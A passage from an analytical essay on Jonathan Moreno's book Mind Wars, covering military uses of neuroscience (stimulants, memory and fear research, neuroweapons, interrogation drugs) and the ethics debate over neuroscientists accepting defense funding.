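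Moreno wrote in 2006 that modafinil was replacing amphetamines among fighter pilots. Doctors normally prescribe it for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. A 2008 report for the Army found that modafinil and amphetamines, each combined with sleeping aids, reduced the mental decline caused by fatigue by similar amounts. This comparison doesn't show that modafinil keeps people sharper than amphetamines do, though it may have other advantages.

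Other substances were further from use. *Review: Mind Wars* says the book covers CX717, a "smart drug" connected with DARPA's Preventing Sleep Deprivation program. In a 2007 DARPA-sponsored study, a nasal dose of orexin-A, a small protein-like molecule that acts in the brain, restored short-term memory in sleep-deprived monkeys.

DARPA's goals went well beyond these results. Its 2003 strategic plan described research into keeping soldiers awake and effective for up to seven days without harmful effects or the use of existing stimulants. Another program, which Moreno calls "peak soldier performance," aimed for three to five days without sleep or food, except perhaps nutrition pills. Restoring one ability in a tired monkey, or keeping a pilot alert through a long mission, falls far short of showing that a person can safely go without sleep for a week.

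### Memory and fear

Moreno thought soldiers might also want better memories, since battle orders can be complicated and a fighter pilot may have to track many targets. His biological example came from Joe Tsien's laboratory at Boston University, where researchers gave mice extra copies of a gene for the NMDA receptor, a nerve-cell protein involved in learning. These mice learned better than normal ones.

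Moreno's engineering example was the "brain prosthesis," a chip intended to restore mental functions in stroke and epilepsy patients. He said it would help "if it could be made to work," and that experts disagreed about whether it could improve a healthy brain. A replacement for damaged tissue might do nothing for someone whose tissue is working.

Moreno worries that a device that bypassed the hippocampus, a brain region that helps form memories, might interfere with our ability to forget useless ones. He quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams, "Forgetting is the most beneficial process we possess." Thieme adds that it isn't helpful to be tormented by memories. The warning is sensible but goes beyond the evidence, since mice that learn faster may still forget normally. Moreno also raises the opposite possibility, that undercover agents could benefit from losing their memories when captured.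 He connects both kinds of change to personal identity, because our idea of who we are depends on what we remember.

In another mouse experiment, Gleb Shumyatsky's team at Rutgers University bred mice without the gene stathmin, which is active in the amygdala, a brain area involved in fear. These mice froze less often than normal mice when they encountered something like a mild shock. Moreno explains that this was because their ability to learn was impaired, not because they were braver. A soldier who was slow to learn what is dangerous would be of little use to an army.

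Moreno doubted that any single human gene corresponds closely to fear. He worried more that an enthusiastic official might screen recruits for a "fear gene" anyway.

### Whether soldiers can refuse

American soldiers often can't refuse medical treatments that a civilian could. Tennison and Moreno quote a passage saying that military law requires soldiers to accept medical interventions that make them fit for duty. Refusing an ordered treatment is disobedience, which can lead to a dishonorable discharge or prison. The passage calls experimental treatments "a harder case," but says the government has tended to defer to commanders in combat.

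This makes the distinction between treatment and enhancement important in practice. A vaccine keeps a soldier fit for duty, but a pill that keeps him awake for three days does so only if his duty requires three days without sleep. Because the military decides what the duty requires, it could turn an enhancement into a compulsory treatment by raising its standard of fitness.

Soldiers may feel pressure to take enhancers even if they have formal permission to refuse. Tennison and Moreno point out that even civilians may feel this pressure if their classmates or colleagues take enhancers, and they consider the risk of coercion much greater in the military. A soldier who says no may be letting down the people who depend on him. Informed consent, which the Nuremberg judges made essential for experiments, is hard to obtain from a soldier whose superiors can give him orders.

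Legal teaching material from Case Western Reserve University (2021) cites the controversy over mandatory anthrax vaccination and raises the questions of how safe an enhancement should be before troops receive it and whether it must be reversible. Reversibility seems especially important for soldiers because most will return to civilian life, and the effects of an implant or an added gene, unlike those of a stimulant, may be permanent. In 2004 Moreno asked who would want to volunteer for the first trial of a memory enhancement and how anyone could review the ethics of such experiments if they were secret.

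### Kass and the French lessons

Moreno connects these questions to an older dispute about whether science might change human nature. He writes that most bioethicists have played down the danger. They note that people already change themselves deliberately in ordinary ways, "like using sleep medication or taking French lessons." On this view, modafinil differs from coffee only in degree, and the main questions are whether it is safe and whether people choose it freely.

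Moreno's example of the opposing view is Leon Kass, a former chairman of the President's Council on Bioethics, who argues that technologies can seem harmless and attractive to each user and still have profound effects on society that nobody can predict. Moreno doesn't pick a side in his Center for American Progress essay, but he says the debate should include military enhancements because security agencies have so much money and influence. In the book, he asks whether there is even a valid distinction between "artificial" enhancements and "natural" ones such as exercise and discipline.

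Naturalness doesn't seem to be the right test for soldiers. Basic training uses nothing artificial, but it is meant to change how recruits respond to fear and authority, and it may change them more than a dose of modafinil would. The French lessons are a poor comparison because students can quit. Kass's concern about society is more persuasive in the military case, because armies compete. If one country's pilots can fly for 40 hours, its rivals have a reason to make theirs do the same, and both sides may end up with exhausted pilots and no advantage. But almost any new technology has unpredictable effects, so Kass's argument doesn't help us decide which enhancements to reject.

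*Mind Wars: Do We Want the Enhanced Military?*, an Oxford blog post about a later lecture by Moreno, argues that whether a more capable army is a good thing depends on its values, because soldiers can pursue bad aims brilliantly and conscientiously. The post suggests watching for technologies that could improve moral decisions. This makes the propranolol question more pressing, since a drug that affected conscience could work against any such improvement.

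### Weapons that act on the nervous system

Military planners also want to make opponents less capable. The book lists many nonlethal weapons, including chemicals that put people to sleep, sickening smells, devices that disrupt thinking with sound or light, and equipment that causes temporary blindness. Moreno points out that all of them affect the brain or nervous system. He attributes some of the interest in them to terrorism, because attacking terrorists with conventional weapons in civilian areas could kill many bystanders.

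These weapons were at very different stages. Working versions of directed sound existed by 2006. Thieme describes "hypersonic sound," a narrow column of sound that people hear only when inside it, and demonstrations in which puzzled pedestrians walked through the noise of a waterfall. Thieme thinks this makes it harder to dismiss people who say that a weapon is putting voices in their heads. A person could indeed hear a voice that others nearby couldn't, but an investigator could check such a claim by stepping into the same column.

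The "active denial system," another weapon in the book, heats the skin with a beam of radiation, causing pain that makes people move away. Moreno reported in 2004 that experts strongly disputed whether Russia had "pulse-wave weapons" that could disrupt signals from the brain to the muscles, or whether such weapons were even possible.

The word "nonlethal" is misleading for sleep-inducing chemicals, or calmatives. A dose large enough to knock out an armed man may kill a child or someone with a weak heart, and nobody can control how much each person in a room inhales. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an anesthetic gas into a Moscow theater where militants were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 100 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Moreno (2012) nevertheless listed calming a hostage situation as a possible use for such aerosols in *Military Mind Wars*.

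The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the use of toxic chemicals as weapons, including those that cause "temporary incapacitation." Calmatives are therefore illegal in war even if their victims are expected to wake up. The treaty has an exception for law enforcement, which some governments could have used to justify calmatives in a hostage rescue. In 2021 its member states decided that this exception doesn't cover spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The treaty doesn't cover sound or heat beams, because they aren't chemicals.

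Oxytocin, a hormone that researchers have linked to trust and generosity, is a more difficult case. The National Research Council's 2008 report called it a "neuropeptide of interest" without explaining why. Tennison and Moreno suggest that using it to weaken a prisoner's psychological defenses might violate the Chemical Weapons Convention. That depends on whether someone made too trusting is "incapacitated," which isn't obvious. A simpler objection is that interrogators would be drugging a prisoner without consent, as the CIA once did with LSD.

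Oxytocin might not work as an interrogation drug. Tennison and Moreno say that it is "far from being confirmed as a truth serum," and even if it reliably increased trust, a trusting prisoner might talk more while knowing nothing useful, or might guess to please the interrogator. Moreno told Burke that some people would still prefer such a drug to waterboarding, particularly if innocent lives were at risk. When Burke asked what would happen if someone used it on American security agents, Moreno agreed that this was part of the problem.

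## Should neuroscientists work with the military? Moreno's answer and its critics

Moreno wants neuroscientists to keep working with the military, despite his worries about drugs that induce trust and soldiers who feel no guilt. He told Burke in 2006 that DARPA's funding should continue and even increase. If universities turned down military grants, he said, the government would do the research "on its own, and secretly," which he thought would be bad for democracy.

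### The case for open ties

Moreno's argument starts from dual use, meaning that armies can adapt findings they didn't pay for. Scientists therefore can't prevent military neuroscience, but they can affect where people do it. University researchers usually publish their results, so outsiders can find out about the work and object to it, which they can't do when the work happens in a secret laboratory. Tennison and Moreno repeated this reasoning in 2012, adding that all the research in their article was public.

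History gives the argument some support. According to The Conversation's *Neuroscience hasn't been weaponized*, military money helped create modern neuroscience after the Second World War, at MIT and Harvard as well as at the Army's Walter Reed institute. Separating the two now would end a connection that has existed since modern neuroscience began.

Open research is also likely to be better research. In the *Nature* review quoted by Mind Hacks, Jennings writes that some of the Pentagon's secret work would do badly in open peer review, and mentions that the military paid for psychic research until 1995. The philosopher James Tabery gives another example in Giordano's *Neurotechnology in National Security and Defense* (2015), a collection of essays. The Air Force once considered spending several million dollars on a "gay bomb," a chemical that would make enemy soldiers too attracted to one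 another to fight. Almost any outside reviewer could have pointed out that gay soldiers fight perfectly well, but the idea became public only through a freedom of information request.

Moreno, who isn't a pacifist, also thinks some of the results could be good. In *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?*, Horgan (2012) quotes *Mind Wars* as predicting that neuroscience may produce measures that are "morally superior to other tactics." A gas that puts people to sleep would be better than a bomb if it worked as intended, but the gas used in the Moscow theater did not work as intended.

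The weakest step in Moreno's argument is the claim that refusing military money drives research underground. The Pentagon already pays for both open and secret research, so the two aren't alternatives. University ties also haven't always kept research in the open. In a 2012 essay for The Scientist, Moreno describes the Society for the Study of Human Ecology, a front organization through which the CIA funded research on hallucinogens and "brainwashing" in the 1950s. The scientists who took its grants never knew the money came from the CIA. Harold Blauer, too, died in a state psychiatric institute, not an Army laboratory. The agencies went to civilian institutions for patients and expertise, so a widespread refusal might have slowed this research instead of just moving it elsewhere.

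Moreno's argument is stronger for DARPA's normal work, where the agency announces a program and its grantees publish. If universities gave up this work, the public would lose the kind of information that made his book possible.

Thieme objects that openness covers only what the agencies leave unclassified. He finds Moreno's calls for accountability reasonable but "theoretical and abstract," because the details people would need to judge a real experiment stay hidden until it is over. Moreno's foreword to Giordano's volume contains a partial answer, that nearly all science of interest to national security is already explicit or implicit in the open literature. That may be true of the science, but much less so of how agencies use it. In the 1950s, for example, LSD was publicly known, but the CIA hid the fact that it was giving the drug to people without telling them.

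Thieme also regards Moreno as an insider of sorts, whose credibility depends on access and whose access depends on "behaving rightly." Moreno later served on National Research Council committees under contract to the Defense Intelligence Agency and DARPA. But in 2008 the committee reporting to the intelligence agency told it that no single brain measurement was ready to detect lies, even though companies were selling such tests. This is probably the best evidence for Moreno's position, since outside scientists who refused to deal with the agency couldn't have given it that advice.

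### A board for neurosecurity

Moreno wanted oversight to accompany the funding. In his 2004 essay, he proposed that the government pay for research on the ethics of these technologies, as its genetics program had done from the beginning. He also proposed an advisory panel inside agencies like DARPA, made up of people with security clearances who did not work for the federal government.

By 2006 he had a larger body in mind, a National Science Advisory Board for Neurosecurity. His model, as he explains in his Center for American Progress essay, was the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the government established at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 2004. Experts from outside government sit on that board and advise every cabinet department, including Defense, on how people might misuse new biological research. The neurosecurity board could also be run by the NIH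 and advise the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. It would bring together branches of neuroscience that had not yet discussed the subject with one another. Moreno called for the board again at a press conference covered in Psychiatric News' *When Does Brain Research Cross Ethical Boundaries?*

A panel with clearances could examine secret projects, but its members couldn't tell the public what they had found. The board would be freer to speak, but Moreno doesn't mention clearances for its members in his essay, and without clearances they would see little that wasn't already public. Both bodies could only advise, so an agency could go ahead with a project against their advice.

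The government doesn't seem to have created the neurosecurity board. In Giordano's volume, published nine years after *Mind Wars*, the ethicist Paolo Benanti was still calling for national and international committees of this kind. DARPA did pay for a 2014 National Research Council report on the ethical, legal and societal issues that new military technologies raise, and Moreno was on the committee that wrote it. The report was useful, but a committee that writes one report can't monitor projects as they develop.

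Tabery thinks the discussion has gone on long enough without a workable plan. He quotes Gusterson's review of the book ("Time to start talking!") and a similar line from Jennings, and replies that such calls "don't actually provide solutions." He considers a ban too extreme and unrealistic. He also rejects a committee with the power to stop research, because universities already have review boards to protect human subjects.

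Tabery proposes a modest plan of his own. Researchers applying for a grant would tell their university whether the defense industry was funding the work, and whether its purpose was to kill, maim or permanently disable people, monitor them covertly, or permanently alter them. If both answers were yes, a committee would respond, for example by finding the researcher a privacy lawyer, suggesting that a psychiatrist join the team, or warning the university's leaders.

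The plan would cost little, and a university could start it without waiting for Congress. But when research has both civilian and military uses, scientists can easily give a harmless answer to the question about purpose. The Duke team that taught monkeys to move a robot arm could truthfully have said that it hoped to help paralyzed people, even though DARPA was also interested in weapons. The plan also wouldn't cover research outside universities.

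### Complicity and money

Jennings finds Moreno's case for contact convincing. But in an excerpt of the review reprinted by the bookseller Fishpond, he also reports Moreno's concession that researchers who take military funding are "in some sense accomplices" in perpetuating the national security state. Jennings describes this as open-ended militarization on a vast budget that, according to many critics, has little to do with the actual threats to the United States.

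The concession is consistent with the case for open ties, which is about consequences. A scientist could be right that refusing a grant would make matters worse and still share responsibility for what the money supports. But the concession does mean that "somebody else would do it in secret" is only a reason to accept complicity and doesn't remove it.

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, in *The militarization of neuroscience* (2007), worries more about how military funding affects scientists. A researcher whose field depends on it may have to accept it or work on something else. Because the same research can have both medical and military uses, researchers can also tell themselves that they are really working for patients. Moreno thinks this dual use makes refusing futile, but it can also keep researchers from thinking about what they are doing.

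Funding for President Obama's BRAIN Initiative gives some idea of the pressure. According to Scientific American's *Why You Should Care about Pentagon Funding of Obama's BRAIN Initiative*, DARPA was to provide $50 million of the first $110 million, compared with $40 million from the NIH and $20 million from the National Science Foundation. The NIH spends far more than this on brain research through its ordinary budget, so most neuroscientists could still find civilian money, though someone who builds brain implants might have had fewer options.

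Gusterson's article, *The militarization of neuroscience*, opens with the Manhattan Project, which was so secret that Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president. A few of its scientists organized a discussion of what the bomb would mean for civilization. Others wrote the Franck Report, which advised against dropping it on cities without first demonstrating it. Gusterson says that neither effort had any discernible effect. The story supports Moreno's view that secrecy prevents debate, but it counts against his hope that scientists can influence the military by staying involved, because these scientists were deeply involved.

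Tennison and Moreno emphasize a later part of the same history, in which nuclear scientists who opposed the weapons contributed to the test-ban treaties of the 1960s and the missile reductions of the 1980s. They also quote Gusterson's remark that most rational people would think "we'll all be better off" if nobody did military neuroscience. They answer that dual use makes such a world unlikely. That is probably right, but Gusterson could agree and still want less military neuroscience.

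In 2005 a defense contractor paid Horgan, a science journalist, for ideas about fighting terrorism. One was to distribute the writings of Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent resistance who had received DARPA money in 1968. It was the only idea Horgan really expected to work and the only one the contractor rejected, as "too political." This is only one anecdote, but it illustrates how an agency can welcome outside advice without changing its aims.

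### Bell's pledge

In 2010 Curtis Bell, an emeritus scientist at Oregon Health & Science University, asked neuroscientists to sign a pledge to refuse certain work. According to Darnovsky (2010), in *Socially Responsible Science*, signers promise to learn how people might use neuroscience to "violate basic human rights or international law," and not to knowingly take part in such uses. Bell's main examples are torture and aggressive war. According to The Sheaf's *A battle of wits* (2011), the pledge also opposes coercive interrogation with drugs that cause pain, anxiety or unwarranted trust. This would presumably include oxytocin if it could produce such trust.

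About 200 neuroscientists had signed the pledge by late 2011, which is very few in a field whose main American society draws about 40,000 people to its annual meeting. A similar pledge by anthropologists attracted more than 1,000 signatures. But Bell reports in Giordano's volume that the neuroscientists who signed came from 17 countries and that Uruguay's neuroscience society adopted the substance of their pledge.

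Moreno responded in The Scientist to the idea that neuroscientists should pledge not to work on anything that might interest the national security establishment. Researchers don't always know who is paying them, he wrote, as the CIA's front organization showed. Some researchers consider defense work patriotic, and scientists can't foresee every use of a discovery. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity contributed to the theory behind the atomic bomb, but it would be strange to blame him for Hiroshima.

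These objections don't apply to Bell's pledge, though they would be good objections to a much broader one. Bell asks people to refuse only what they would knowingly do, so a scientist deceived by a front organization hasn't broken the pledge, and Einstein wouldn't have either. He also explicitly allows signers to take military money, so Tabery makes a similar mistake when he presents Bell as an advocate of refusing all defense funding.

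Bell is partly responsible for the confusion, because he adds that signers may not work for a military "engaged in torture or aggressive war" and leaves them to decide which militaries those are. An American signer who thought the 2003 invasion of Iraq was an aggressive war would have had to refuse all Pentagon work, while one who thought the war was lawful could have taken a DARPA grant without breaking the pledge. Moreno's point that scientists disagree about defense work therefore applies to Bell's pledge too.

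The pledge otherwise allows open ties to the military. A neuroscientist could accept DARPA's money for an artificial arm and refuse to help with interrogations. The pledge would also not obviously push research into secrecy, since it leaves most military research alone. It adds a commitment to refuse some work, which Moreno's advisory board lacks. Bell said in 2011, "It's not enough just to study the issue of ethics."

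Len Rubenstein, a former director of Physicians for Human Rights, made a related criticism at a 2010 meeting where Moreno also spoke. He thought that discussions of military science focused on professional ethics and scientific integrity and left out human rights, except for the rights of research subjects (Badger, *Neuroscience and National Security*, 2010). He argued that weapons designed to manipulate personality violate rights, and cited Article 22 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which mentions "the free development of his personality." Article 22 is mainly about social security, so it is a weak basis for a rule about weapons. But Rubenstein's general point is important because openness is only a procedure, and a government could discuss a cruel weapon in public, take expert advice and then build it.

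### How reviewers read the book

Reviewers mostly welcomed *Mind Wars* for raising the subject. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* extract posted by Bellevue Literary Press calls it "not the last word" on this area of neuroscience but the first. Sharon Begley wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2006 that neuroscientists had been "strangely silent" and should speak up before it was too late. *Publishers Weekly* praised the book's final chapter on ethics. In the *American Journal of Bioethics* in 2008, Jonathan Marks called the book "groundbreaking" and commended its discussion of dignity and cognitive liberty, the freedom to control one's own mind.

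Most of these judgments come from extracts that publishers and booksellers chose to promote the book, so they probably make the reception look warmer than it was. The page advertising the 2012 edition of *Mind Wars* quotes a sentence from Thieme's review that likens the book's world to Philip K. Dick's novel *A Scanner Darkly*. In the review, this sentence is part of a complaint about how secrecy distorts the whole subject, including Moreno's view of it. The page credits the line to *Conspiracy Times*, although Moreno is anxious to distance himself from conspiracy theories.

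Readers also disagreed about the book's purpose. Sally Satel, a psychiatrist at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called it optimistic and praised its case for "the transparent collaboration of the academy and the military." Gusterson found it "fascinating and frightening" and read it as a warning, early enough that public discussion could still redirect the research. Satel's comment dates from May 2006, and Lawrence Korb, a former assistant secretary of defense, praised the book that April. The book came out months later, so both comments are endorsements rather than reviews.

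The book contains evidence for both readings. Moreno describes applications that alarm him, then recommends more money for the agency pursuing them. Satel and Gusterson disagree mainly over whether openness is enough to make that funding sensible despite his concerns.

### The debate after 2006

Neuroethicists soon wrote more about national security, including a 2007 article by Turhan Canli and colleagues in the *American Journal of Bioethics* and Marks's "A Neuroskeptic's Guide to Neuroethics and National Security" in 2010. Marks worried that neuroscientists and security officials might become too enchanted with each other, a danger of the close contact Moreno recommends. Benanti explains in Giordano's volume that Marks was especially concerned about the use of brain scans and drugs on detainees. Yet Marks, like Moreno, wanted a national advisory committee on neurosecurity, with scientific,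 ethical and legal experts.

Other neuroethicists published responses alongside Marks's article. Benanti accepted the need for scrutiny but wanted people to distinguish neuroscience from the technologies built with it, which he thought raised most of the ethical problems. James Giordano and two coauthors emphasized preparedness. In a 2011 journal issue described in The Sheaf, Giordano and Chris Forsythe argued that the United States should do its own research because other countries were investing heavily in brain science with possible offensive uses. They said this need not mean stockpiling weapons. That distinction might not reassure a rival government. In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists don't believe in souls*, Horgan asked whether such research would make the world safer or start an arms race.

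Bell, Tabery and some of those who responded to Marks cite *Mind Wars*, so the book was part of this debate. It is harder to say how much of the debate it caused. Moreno recalls in his foreword to Giordano's volume that academics were holding neuroethics meetings before he wrote *Mind Wars*, although almost nobody with national security experience attended. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and the arguments over torture would have given neuroethicists reasons to take up the subject anyway.

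Moreno sees the National Research Council's work for security agencies as a sign of growing ethical awareness. Horgan was critical of the council's 2009 report for the Army, *Opportunities in Neuroscience for Future Army Applications*, which he called an "unabashed pitch for militarizing brain research." He recalled that when Moreno was writing his book, neuroscientists had seemed embarrassed about their ties to the Pentagon, but now prominent ones were signing such a report. It isn't surprising that the committee found opportunities, since the Army had asked for them, but the report still shows that scientists can become more open about military work without becoming more critical of it.

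The 2012 revised edition of *Mind Wars* added material on deep brain stimulation, neurohormones and enhanced interrogation. That year, Moreno wrote in The Scientist that he could see no reasonable objection to neuroscientists helping draft international conventions on the use of their work in conflict. He warned that governments can take decades to reach binding agreements and asked what they were waiting for.

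Tabery, who attributes a similar proposal to the first edition, doubts that countries with such different politics could agree on something so close to national security. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that they sometimes can, but its members could ban the use of toxic chemicals as weapons without giving up anything hospitals needed. A treaty on brain-machine interfaces would have to distinguish a pilot's implant from a paralyzed patient's.
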